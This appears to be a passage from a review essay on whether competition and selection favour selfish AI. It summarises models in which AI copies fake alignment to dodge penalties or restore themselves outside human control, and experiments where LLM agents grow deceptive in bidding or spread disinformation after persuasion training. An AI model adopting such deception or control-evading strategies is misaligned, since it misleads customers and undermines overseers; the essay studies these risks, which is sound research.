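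The mixed lineages depend on Lo and Zhao's assumption that copies with the same weights choose independently, so that some serve people while others don't. That assumption may not suit AI systems. If all the copies of a lineage do the same thing in each cycle, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. For the lineage with failures in 2% of cycles and no bonus, the required accuracy then rises from 85.5% to about 99.4%.

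It is also unclear what would count as a failure in the real world. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that eliminate every copy of a system, with no one restoring it. Developers keep backups of their models, so an ordinary outage wouldn't eliminate every copy. A closer parallel might be a company that withdraws a model after an incident and then decides whether to bring it back.

### How the protection can disappear

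AI systems might come to depend less on people. A lineage can protect itself by serving people in return for their help, or it can use the same resources to restore itself. Selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. Once self-restoration does, the aligned share drops straight to zero, and the lineage still invests in protection but no longer gets it from people. Growth can have a similar effect even if AI technology stays the same, because a fixed amount of human help has to cover more copies.

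People may also stop checking which systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, and if everyone benefits from the resulting alignment, each person does better by leaving it to others. Lo and Zhao model the willingness to check as an inherited trait, which would change over human generations. That seems far too slow, since one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations in their model. But companies and governments have the same incentive to leave checking to others, and they can stop much sooner.

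Even if some alignment lasts, it may be too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow, that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common. They drew 400,000 parameter combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with no bonuses and no self-restoration. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them, and in 36.4% when they added a bonus of 20%. They stress that these percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the parameters' real values.

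Chance also matters. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, 52% reached the level of alignment people needed within ten human generations. The runs differed only in when failures happened. Early failures slowed the growth of AI, which gave the human population time to grow and offer more help.

AI lineages' dependence on people still gives people some protection. If the lineages can't restore themselves at all, they can't drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer AI copies, and further failures reduce the AI population until it does less harm.

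### Penalties and false appearances

People can also penalise harmful systems instead of rewarding helpful ones. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that removes some of the successors of any copy people judge to be self-directed. In their model, being aligned reduces a copy's successors by 10%, and people misjudge honest and self-directed copies 10% of the time. A self-directed copy can avoid the penalty by giving up 15% of its successors to look aligned, or 20% to multiply outside human control.

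If the penalty is below about 12%, self-directed copies that make no effort to hide it grow fastest. Between 12% and 56%, genuinely aligned copies do. Above 56%, copies that only look aligned take over, because people misjudge some honest copies and penalize them too. With a penalty of 90%, an honest copy keeps 81.9% of its successors on average, while one that puts effort into looking aligned keeps 85%.

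More accurate judgment would help more than a heavier penalty. If people misjudged copies only 5% of the time, the upper limit would disappear, and any penalty above about 11% would favour genuine alignment. This holds only because looking aligned takes more resources than being aligned, and if it took fewer, no penalty would work.

Alignment that people achieve through control may also fade once they lose control. If people then help all AI systems equally, and aligned systems reproduce 5% less per generation than self-directed ones, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its initial value after 50 generations.

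### How far the models answer Cowen

In both models, people help decide which AI systems multiply, which is the feature Cowen mentioned first. In Harris's model, people decide this entirely, so it describes a breeder scenario throughout. Lo and Zhao's model covers the move towards an ecosystem scenario, because its AI lineages can gain the ability to restore themselves without human help.

His request for contracts has been met less fully. Lo and Zhao's model includes a bonus for aligned copies, which resembles payment by results, but the copies act on inherited probabilities and don't decide how hard to work in response to it. Harris's model also leaves out communication between programs and strategic responses to people. Real agents already communicate. According to Brennan and colleagues, the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack used a shared software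 registry as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents that can coordinate may also be able to mislead people together, and neither model allows for that.

In both models, people can mistake the appearance of good behaviour for the real thing, but the results differ. In Harris's model, a program can be both useful and deceptive, so selection can produce systems that help people and also mislead them. In Lo and Zhao's model, a copy that spends resources on looking aligned does so instead of helping. In both cases, selection depends on people's decisions, including their mistakes, and good intentions don't correct it.

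Neither model supports the claim that natural selection favours selfish AI in general. If people reward what actually benefits them, Harris's locking condition preserves and spreads it. If accurate rewards make up for the disadvantage of being aligned, selection in Lo and Zhao's model makes every copy aligned. Hendrycks's conclusion holds under particular conditions, such as poor judgment or AI systems that no longer need human help. The models don't show how likely those conditions are, so they support neither a figure like 80% nor a much lower one.

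They also leave out the choices of many different buyers, which Cowen's Marginal Revolution post treated as the main question. Harris uses a single measure of fitness, and nobody in Lo and Zhao's model wants a ruthless agent. Better judgment helps in their model because everyone who judges AI systems is looking for the same good behaviour. If a buyer profited from ruthlessness, better judgment would help that buyer find a ruthless system.

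## Experiments with competing language-model agents

Harris's programs and Lo and Zhao's lineages are mathematical abstractions. Since 2024, several research groups have had real language models compete in small artificial markets and games, and recorded which behaviour became more common.

A behaviour can become more common in several ways. Researchers may copy successful agents and remove unsuccessful ones, train a single model on what has won before, or let an agent rewrite its own instructions after a contest. Only the first is natural selection in the strict sense, because training and rewriting change an individual without giving any variant more copies than another. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats a training run as the development of one individual, and applies the Price equation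 to whole trained models and their successors.

### A market in arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) is the clearest test of selection so far. Its 20 agents earned money in a market by solving arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in each round they all got the same problem. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

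Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If its balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and picked one of the five most profitable agents at random. They had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" and gave the result to a new agent, which inherited nothing else.

In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer and could write as much as they liked. In the other, they paid 1 unit per output token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) and nothing for errors. A neutral condition had no payments, and the researchers replaced two random agents each round with altered copies of other random agents. They ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

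| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The payment rules were harsh at first. In the market with fines, an agent had to get 80% of its sums right to break even. At 37%, it would lose an average of 215 units a round and go bankrupt in about five rounds. By the end, the average agent was earning 70 units a round. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent made money only if it answered in fewer than 100 tokens. The average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so the financial pressure had eased but not stopped. In eight of the ten runs, the final population all descended from a single founder.

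The inherited prompts were in plain English, so Pilgrim and colleagues could read what had evolved. Late prompts in the market with fines contained advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the other market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

### Why accuracy fell when errors were free

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though the market did not penalize it directly. This happened because accuracy and length are correlated traits, meaning they share an underlying cause and so change together under selection. A language model multiplies large numbers much more reliably if it writes out the steps, and every step uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from the markets.

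The Price equation describes the effect exactly. If each extra token lowers fitness by β and nothing else affects it, the selection term for accuracy is

Cov(fitness, accuracy) = −β × Cov(tokens, accuracy)

Accurate agents use more tokens, so the right-hand side is negative and accuracy falls.

In a hypothetical example, a careful agent uses 450 tokens and gets 90% of its sums right, while a quick one uses 150 tokens and gets 10% right. The careful agent loses 350 units a round and is bankrupt after three rounds. The quick agent loses 50 units a round and can last 20 rounds. Each time a quick agent replaces a careful one in a population of 20, average accuracy drops by four percentage points.

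A fine for errors would reverse this only if it exceeded 375 units per error, because each round the quick agent saves 300 units on tokens and makes 0.8 more errors. With a fine of 200, selection would still favour the quick agent.

Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose a link that researchers already understood. They suspect many others exist, and mention that models trained to write insecure code also misbehave in unrelated ways. A company that selects its agents for low cost or high sales could be changing several other traits without knowing it.

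### Selection without scheming

The fall in accuracy could not have been scheming, in which a system secretly pursues an aim of its own while appearing to cooperate. The agents had no information about the payment rule, their rivals or the possibility of bankruptcy. They received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. Claude had no information about the incentives when it rewrote the prompts either, so nothing in the market could knowingly exploit the rule. Similarly, the industry in Alchian's example could come to use less labour without any of its businessmen intending it.

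Pilgrim and colleagues say the cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish ones Hendrycks describes. The resemblance is real, but these agents never interacted, so they did not harm each other. The harm would fall on a customer who paid 100 units for a wrong answer, so this is an evolutionary trap only for people outside the competition.

The neutral condition also guards against mistaking the effects of rewriting for those of selection. Claude might tend to make prompts longer and more thorough whenever it rewrites them, which would raise accuracy without any selection. In the Price equation, this effect belongs to the second term, the change in transmission. Picking agents at random makes the selection term zero on average, so any steady trend in the neutral condition should come from the rewriting.

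Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%. Taken alone, this rise has a p-value of 0.039, so chance would produce one at least as large about 4% of the time. But Pilgrim and colleagues ran 12 such tests, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.117, above the usual limit of 0.05. A 29-point rise is still hard to ignore in an experiment with only ten runs, and they don't rule out that the rewriting was biased.

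If the bias is real, it might explain some of the 57-point rise in accuracy in the market with fines. It probably explains less than half, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, so there was far less rewriting than in the neutral condition. Final accuracy was also higher with fines than without selection, though the difference was only just significant (corrected p = 0.041). The evidence that selection caused the collapse in the other market is stronger, since any bias towards thoroughness would have worked against the collapse.

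### Cooperation in populations that know the rules

An earlier experiment had no neutral condition, and its results are harder to interpret. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a donor game. In each round, an agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. Donors could see how recipients had recently behaved. The half with the most resources at the end survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This is selection on a population, but the agents knew the rules, including that the best performers would survive, so they could also plan.

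Over ten generations, cooperation rose in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly in all five with GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The three Claude runs in which cooperation rose began with average donations of 50% or more, while the other two began with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may grow only if it starts above some threshold, as in a coordination game, but five runs are too few to establish this.

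When agents could also spend resources to reduce another agent's resources, Claude agents did so in 0.06% of encounters and ended up with more resources on average than without the option. Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer.

New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Some of the change may therefore have come from how each model rewrites strategies, a bias that Pilgrim and colleagues later tried to measure.

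Later studies used other games and newer models. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had language models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies then competed in a simulated population, where higher-scoring strategies were more likely to be copied. Cooperation usually did well. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test with four newer models and three styles of prompt. When each type started with a third of the population, the cooperative type won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The neutral type, which also cooperates most of the time, narrowly led in the other two.

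Aggression fails in this game because cooperative strategies retaliate. With one prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned 3.0 per round against each other, while its aggressive strategies earned 1.1 against the cooperative ones. Mistakes weaken this protection. When 10% of moves flipped at random and aggressive agents started as two thirds of the population, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Without selection, they would take over in 67% of runs by chance, so selection no longer worked strongly against them.

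Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found worse outcomes in larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, who each chose an AI assistant and instructed it to act selfishly or for the collective good. The assistants played three games with shared resources in groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to copy the assistant and instructions of those with higher payoffs. In the groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate and the total payoff was low.

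In one of their games, each player can keep 1 unit or put it into a pool, which is doubled and shared equally. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. A contributor recovers less of her own unit as the group grows, from 0.50 in a group of 4 to 0.03 in a group of 64.

Zúñiga Bolívar does not settle why the two studies disagree, but differences between the games may explain it. Retaliation works best between two players, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the larger games, the assistants saw only how many others had cooperated, not which ones.

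Model rankings haven't lasted either. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in the donor game, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. So a developer's record in one game is a poor guide to how its next model will behave in another.

### Training a model to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) looked at training instead of selection. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The models had instructions to be truthful. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 readers with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred from each pair.

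El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments, which made it slightly more successful on average. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. The second version produced these results:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Type of falsehood | Before | After |
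|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts also increased for both models. But the absolute rates of falsehood stayed low, which is hard to see from the abstract because it gives relative increases. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions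 of the training. The version that increased sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by 5.7%.

Human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result. However, they only read the pitches. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. A real buyer who received a different case might return it and leave a bad review.

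The harm also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personality. The models' success grew by a similar amount or more, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. Disinformation in the campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So in these models, dishonesty is correlated with audience success, but less strongly than length was with accuracy in the arithmetic market.

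This training resembles selection, since it keeps winning messages and discards losing ones. But it only adjusts the parameters of one model, and no model spreads by displacing another. Selection among models would begin if companies with models trained this way took customers from companies without them, which the experiment didn't test.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities and costs. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' claims, and an auditor, who saw the private descriptions and counted false claims. After a session, the bidding agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

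When the instructions didn't mention deception, the models won 2–10% of contracts before rewriting those instructions and 20–48% afterwards. The share of speaking turns that contained deception rose for every model, from 36–64% to 48–78%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common.

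The experiment doesn't support this conclusion. The agents were already telling at least one falsehood in 84–94% of sessions before they rewrote anything, so deception didn't emerge during the experiment. Each agent also made only one revision. A test of evolutionary stability would need a population of deceivers and a few honest agents that could spread or die out.

It is also unclear how much deception helped. Win rates rose several times over while deception became only somewhat more frequent, so the new instructions may have improved the bids in other ways. When Ying and colleagues told Gemini to favour honest strategies, it won every contract. Despite that instruction, by their own count it made more false claims per session than when it had no such guidance, although the claims were concentrated in fewer turns.

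*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. In a simulated world, 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to gather food or die. In one game they attacked each other 76 times, and only three survived. In another version agents could also reproduce, and half of them chose partners from the other half. There were no attacks, and 12 of 19 agents survived, including offspring. Pasichnyk attributes the difference to a milder form of selection, in which agents compete for mates instead of survival.

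A single game gives limited support for that conclusion. The peaceful version had a smaller map, a different game engine and 40 turns instead of 60, and it let agents send messages. Agents needed the same amount of food per turn in both versions. Selection also had little chance to act, because only three offspring were born and no strategies passed from one game to the next. The results mainly show the same model responding differently to different circumstances. That might be useful to people who design such environments, but it is weak evidence about evolution.

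### From simulated markets to real ones

Real customers can check what they buy and switch suppliers. A firm that needed correct sums would notice if nine in ten were wrong, and would start paying for accuracy. Companies do pay for the tokens their agents use, so the pressure to be brief is real. Pilgrim and colleagues expect it to do the most damage where buyers can't or don't check the results, but their experiment doesn't show how much real work is like that. El and Zou likewise note that real users may know enough to penalise invented claims, which their simulated readers had little chance to do.

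We also can't infer from the experiments how fast real systems would change. The market that charged for tokens replaced a tenth of its agents after every arithmetic problem, and its rules never changed. Businesses take longer to find out whether an agent is making money, and their managers can change what they reward when they dislike the results.

In one respect, the arithmetic market may make the problem look easier than it is. Anyone who read a prompt that required silence could guess why the sums were wrong and replace the prompt to restore accuracy. Deployed agents can also differ in their parameters, tools and stored memories, where a harmful change may be much harder to find.

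In all the population experiments, researchers designed the rules for success and controlled the copying, so these experiments are breeder scenarios. They therefore provide no evidence that competition will cause people to lose control of copying, as Hendrycks expects. But they weaken the reassurance that Boudry and Friederich draw from domestication. Pilgrim and colleagues had more control over their agents than any dog breeder has over dogs, and when they selected only for cheap answers, they bred agents that could hardly do the job.

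## Selection among future agents in the long run

The researchers who ran the arithmetic market could change its payments or end it whenever they liked. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom considers a future in which competition continues and nobody has that power. He fears that everything that makes life worth living could disappear even as life became ever more complex and productive, without any decline in intelligence.

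### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

Bostrom's scenarios begin with mind uploading, a hypothetical technique for scanning a human brain in enough detail that a computer could run it as a program. An upload could copy itself the way a computer copies any other file.

In the first scenario, engineers learn to split uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs its accounts done can rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping its own ability to add. It may then rent a language module, and finally an executive module that examines its goals and manages its property. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more. Some uploads might keep all their faculties because they enjoy using them, but more efficient uploads would outcompete them.

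Eventually there might be no whole minds left, and perhaps no consciousness. Most people assume that a corporation feels nothing beyond what its members feel, and that a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain does that part no wrong. If the economy consisted only of things like these, some more complex than a human mind and some less, it could be enormously rich with no one to benefit. For Bostrom, the disaster would be the loss of consciousness rather than the replacement of biological humans by machines, since he thinks a mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

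The most efficient unit might still be about as complex as a human mind, for example if an arithmetic module worked well only with a language module made to fit it. But human minds evolved under the constraints of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or connect to another brain at high speed. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to expect anything like a human mind to stay competitive once those constraints are gone.

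In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People like jokes, music, sport and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. If these tastes no longer give an advantage, competition could favour minds that do nothing but dull, repetitive work, perhaps to make tiny improvements in some economic measure.

### What the scenarios assume

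Copying has to take little time and few resources. Many people today have far fewer children than they could support, and even a couple who want a large family can have only about one child a year. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and its copies would need no childhood. If uploads doubled in number every day, one would become more than a thousand in ten days, which is far faster than any economy grows.

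Resources also have to be scarce, but unlimited copying would soon make them so. Settling space would only delay this. Even if settlers expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained resources would grow only with the square of time, and a population that keeps doubling would eventually outgrow it. Income per upload would fall until few could afford another copy. Bostrom therefore thinks modern prosperity may be temporary. It depends on slow human reproduction and on desires that don't maximise the number of our descendants.

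Finally, the traits that people value have to reduce fitness, though even a small reduction is enough. If a love of music reduced the number of an upload's copies by 5% each month, music lovers would fall from half of the population to about 4% in five years. This assumption is the least secure of the three, because play and art might help fitness at least as much as they hurt it.

They could do so as displays. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy bird can afford, so it is a reliable sign of health. Jokes and poetry might likewise survive among uploads as proof of a capable mind. Bostrom can't rule this out, but he has three doubts:

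- Many of nature's extravagant displays attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying.
- Uploads might have cheaper ways to prove their qualities. A bank already looks at a borrower's statements and ignores his watch, and an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly.
- The displays that survive might be worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

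These doubts don't show that play would disappear, but they are enough for a paper that aims only to shake its readers' confidence.

Bostrom also describes two ways that agents who still enjoy life, whom he calls eudaemonic, could lose the competition. They might run out of resources and die, or they might survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. He thinks even the second outcome would be a disaster, because other agents would use up resources that could have supported far more good lives.

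### The race to settle space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers spreading through space from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. At each oasis they build up resources and launch small craft called seeds towards other oases, which belong to whoever gets there first. The settlers have varied aims and nobody controls them all. Hanson, an economist, argues that after long enough the frontier will consist of those who spread at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever the first settlers wanted.

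His main equation gives the number of seeds from one colony that can be expected to survive the flight:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources a colony has for making seeds, C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. R grows with the time a colony waits before launching, and A grows with the distance the seeds fly. If each generation advances a distance x in a time T, colonies at the frontier end up using the strategy that makes x/T as large as possible while keeping G at least 1.

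In a hypothetical example, each seed takes one unit of resources to make and flies at half the speed of light, and nine out of ten surviving seeds die in every ten light years of flight. Colonies grow quickly at first and then more slowly. The table gives the greatest distance at which one seed can be expected to arrive.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light years) | Years per generation | Average speed (fraction of light speed) |
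|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 100 | 20 | 55 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |

Of these strategies, launching after 15 years is the fastest. Ninety-nine of the hundred seeds die on the way, and the survivor founds the next colony. If more than one usually survived, some settlers could accept more losses to spread faster, by launching earlier or flying further, and their descendants would become the new frontier. Settlers at the frontier therefore multiply enormously at each oasis but lose nearly all of that growth on the way to the next.

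Colonies at this frontier would devote a lot of resources to making tougher seeds. If a better design halved the death rate per light year, a colony would need to launch only ten seeds instead of a hundred for one to arrive, so it would put up to ten times as many resources into each. The advantage grows on longer flights, and Hanson calculates that a million tougher seeds can be worth a trillion ordinary ones.

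In this race, a colony that uses any of its resources to live well falls behind. If settlers use half of their resources for their own enjoyment, they can launch only 50 seeds after 15 years, and their best average speed falls from 0.364 to 0.347 of the speed of light. After 10,000 years they are about 170 light years behind rivals from the same starting point, and every oasis they reach already has an owner.

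Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers in a hurry would ignore resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's light. He suggests that a wave of such settlers may have passed our solar system already, which would explain why we see so much unused starlight and no visitors. Slower settlers might follow and use what the first wave left, but Hanson says he hasn't studied this possibility carefully.

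### How much time selection would have

Hanson's result depends on nobody being able to enforce claims to empty oases. In an online discussion in March 1998, he argued that enforcement would be difficult because the frontier already moves as fast as anyone can sustain, so the resources needed to catch settlers who slip ahead of it grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to model it.

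The result also needs many generations. With hops of 20 light years, a lineage takes 50 million generations to cross a billion light years, which is enough for selection. *Space races* contrasts this with a model in which settlers fly very long distances, so settlement takes only a few generations and uses limited resources. A type that leaves 10% more descendants per generation would grow from 1% of a population to 99% in about 97 generations, but would reach only 1.3% in three. If long flights are practical, the values of the first settlers might matter more than selection along the way.

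In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict a lot from physical limits and selection because living things coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe. If our descendants coordinate on a larger scale, similar predictions about them may fail.

### Why patience may matter more than indifference

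The settlers who fell behind in the example spent half their resources as they went. They could have put everything into the race and enjoyed the gains afterwards. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi traces this point to Carl Shulman, who argued in 2012 that a civilisation devoted to happy lives could spread almost exactly as fast as one devoted only to spreading, because it could postpone the happy lives until the race was over.

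The postponement puts a seed at very little disadvantage. The seed already has to carry star maps, engineering knowledge and software capable of building a colony, so an extra instruction to create good lives once there is nowhere left to settle would take up a tiny part of its memory and might slow it by one part in a trillion.

To see how much such differences matter, suppose two civilisations start ten light years apart. One wants only to spread, and travels at the frontier speed of 0.364. Each oasis goes to whoever reaches it first, and seeds can fly through space that others have claimed. If the faster civilisation is k times as fast as the other, the slower one ends up with a sphere whose radius is k/(k² − 1) times the starting distance between them.

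| What the slower civilisation does | Its speed (fraction of light speed) | Radius of its territory |
|---|---|---|
| Spends half its resources as it goes | 0.347 | about 106 light years |
| Gives up 1% of its speed | 0.360 | about 500 light years |
| Saves everything, but carries the extra instruction | 0.364 | about 5 trillion light years |

The first two civilisations are soon surrounded, but the third never is, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light years out of reach. It gets roughly half of what it could have reached.

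In this model, settlers who will eventually use their resources for happiness do almost as well as settlers who never will. But selection strongly favours those who can wait, which excludes most people as they are now. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year values a reward 10,000 years away at less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the same reward today, and in that time even the fastest settlers would have gone only about 3,600 light years. The winners might care about happiness, but they would be unusually patient agents, or machines built by such agents.

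Patient settlers also need something left to enjoy. If they burn as much as their rivals to keep up, they win half of what little remains. Hanson's slow-burning trunks reduce this problem, since patient settlers can come back to them. The last oases are also safer, because once almost nothing is left to claim, patient settlers have no reason to burn what they hold for a little more speed.

### Whether patient agents can keep their values

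The settlers who reach the end of the race must still want what the first settlers wanted. If each generation had a one in a million chance of losing the original purpose for good, practically no lineage would still have it after 50 million generations. If the chance were one in a trillion, more than 99.99% of lineages would keep it. Digital copying makes the lower rate conceivable, since a machine can compare several copies of its instructions and correct errors.

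Bostrom agrees that advanced agents could almost eliminate copying errors, but he worries about changes from other sources. Agents grow, learn and acquire new abilities, and these may combine in ways nobody foresaw. A society could prevent such changes by banning all experiments, but he thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

Selection makes preserving values harder for patient settlers than for rivals who care only about spreading. If a rival's descendant stops to enjoy itself, it falls behind, and the lineage stays as it was. But a patient settler's descendant that forgets about happiness and just keeps spreading doesn't fall behind. Competition doesn't remove this kind of drift, so patient settlers have to rely entirely on their own safeguards.

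Bostrom considered an economic version of the argument for patience. In a free market, agents who value good lives could invest for a time and then spend the returns on what they enjoy. He gives three reasons why this might not protect them:

- More productive agents could rob them, either openly or by influencing governments to pass unfair laws.
- Their own values, or those of their descendants, could change.
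- The survival of good lives far in the future is a public good. A million people might all want it, but each one's contribution makes almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else.

The third reason threatens patience even among people who care about the distant future. To stay patient, they would have to value their own contribution or find a way to make everyone contribute. The first reason is less certain than it looks. When two types compete for the same ecological niche, the less efficient one usually dies out, but Bostrom points out that intelligent agents can form alliances. If advanced agents can commit themselves permanently and prove it, some who enjoy life might join the winning side and be safe afterwards.

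### Copying a rival's strategy

The researcher Paul Christiano generalised the argument as the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy a harmful AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. If agents with good values hold 99 of 100 equal shares of the world's resources, they can use each share in the same way as the hundredth is used, and together they should keep about 99% of the influence. They may still have to compete ruthlessly, but they can then use what they win as they like.

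The assumption doesn't require people to do the work themselves. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a guard to protect her children doesn't have to be good at fighting. Similarly, people might own tireless AI workers and spend the proceeds on their own lives, even if no human could compete for a job. Bostrom's joyless workers would then be much less worrying, provided they weren't suffering and somebody else benefited from their work.

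Carlsmith also thinks that writers such as Alexander treat two different problems as one. The first is the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two civilisations might both burn galaxies to go slightly faster, even though each would rather build something with them, so both would gain from an agreement to slow down.

The other problem is that good values can be at a disadvantage even if nobody wastes anything. Carlsmith gives the example of agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Others can bargain with an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, because it has a use for galaxies. Locust-like agents want to burn the galaxies, and they would refuse an agreement to slow down because they value the race itself.

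He lists other ways in which copying a rival might fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or break promises.
- The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents would count as a loss and their rivals wouldn't.
- Good agents may have to protect fragile human bodies.
- Some agents may not care whether their successors share their values, and so save the cost of making sure.
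- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- Agents that don't stop to reflect may act faster, even if they would regret the result on reflection.

A lineage that checks its successors' values could lose a long competition to one that doesn't, even if checking reduced its growth by only 1% in each generation. Patient settlers can't skip the checks, because their strategy fails if their descendants forget its purpose. They can limit the lost growth by leaving long intervals between generations, or by making the checks use almost no resources.

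How much locusts would win is uncertain. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving them completely unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, and thought that serious precautions would be needed if war in space didn't favour the defender strongly enough. The guess depends on views about physics and warfare that nobody can yet test. Carlsmith is wary of people who say they are confident that space favours defence.

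I think Shulman's argument shows that competition need not eliminate everything people value, at least where settlers can postpone what they value with little loss, as with building a concert hall. The argument doesn't extend to traits that agents need to exercise all the time. Honesty, for example, isn't much use to anyone if a settler practises it only after the race has ended. Postponement also does little for the minds that work during the race, which could last for billions of years.

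### When the future is nobody's choice

Assadi starts from a different question, whether anyone will choose the future at all. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He would still count a future as chosen if a society set up forms of competition, such as markets or elections, because it wanted their results.

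Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land could feed more of them. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and the hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

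He describes two ways competition could shape the long run. If technology eventually stops improving, the most competitive practices at that point could last indefinitely. Competition could also change what decision-makers want, so that even if they later gained the power to stop competing and choose freely, they would choose according to the values competition had given them.

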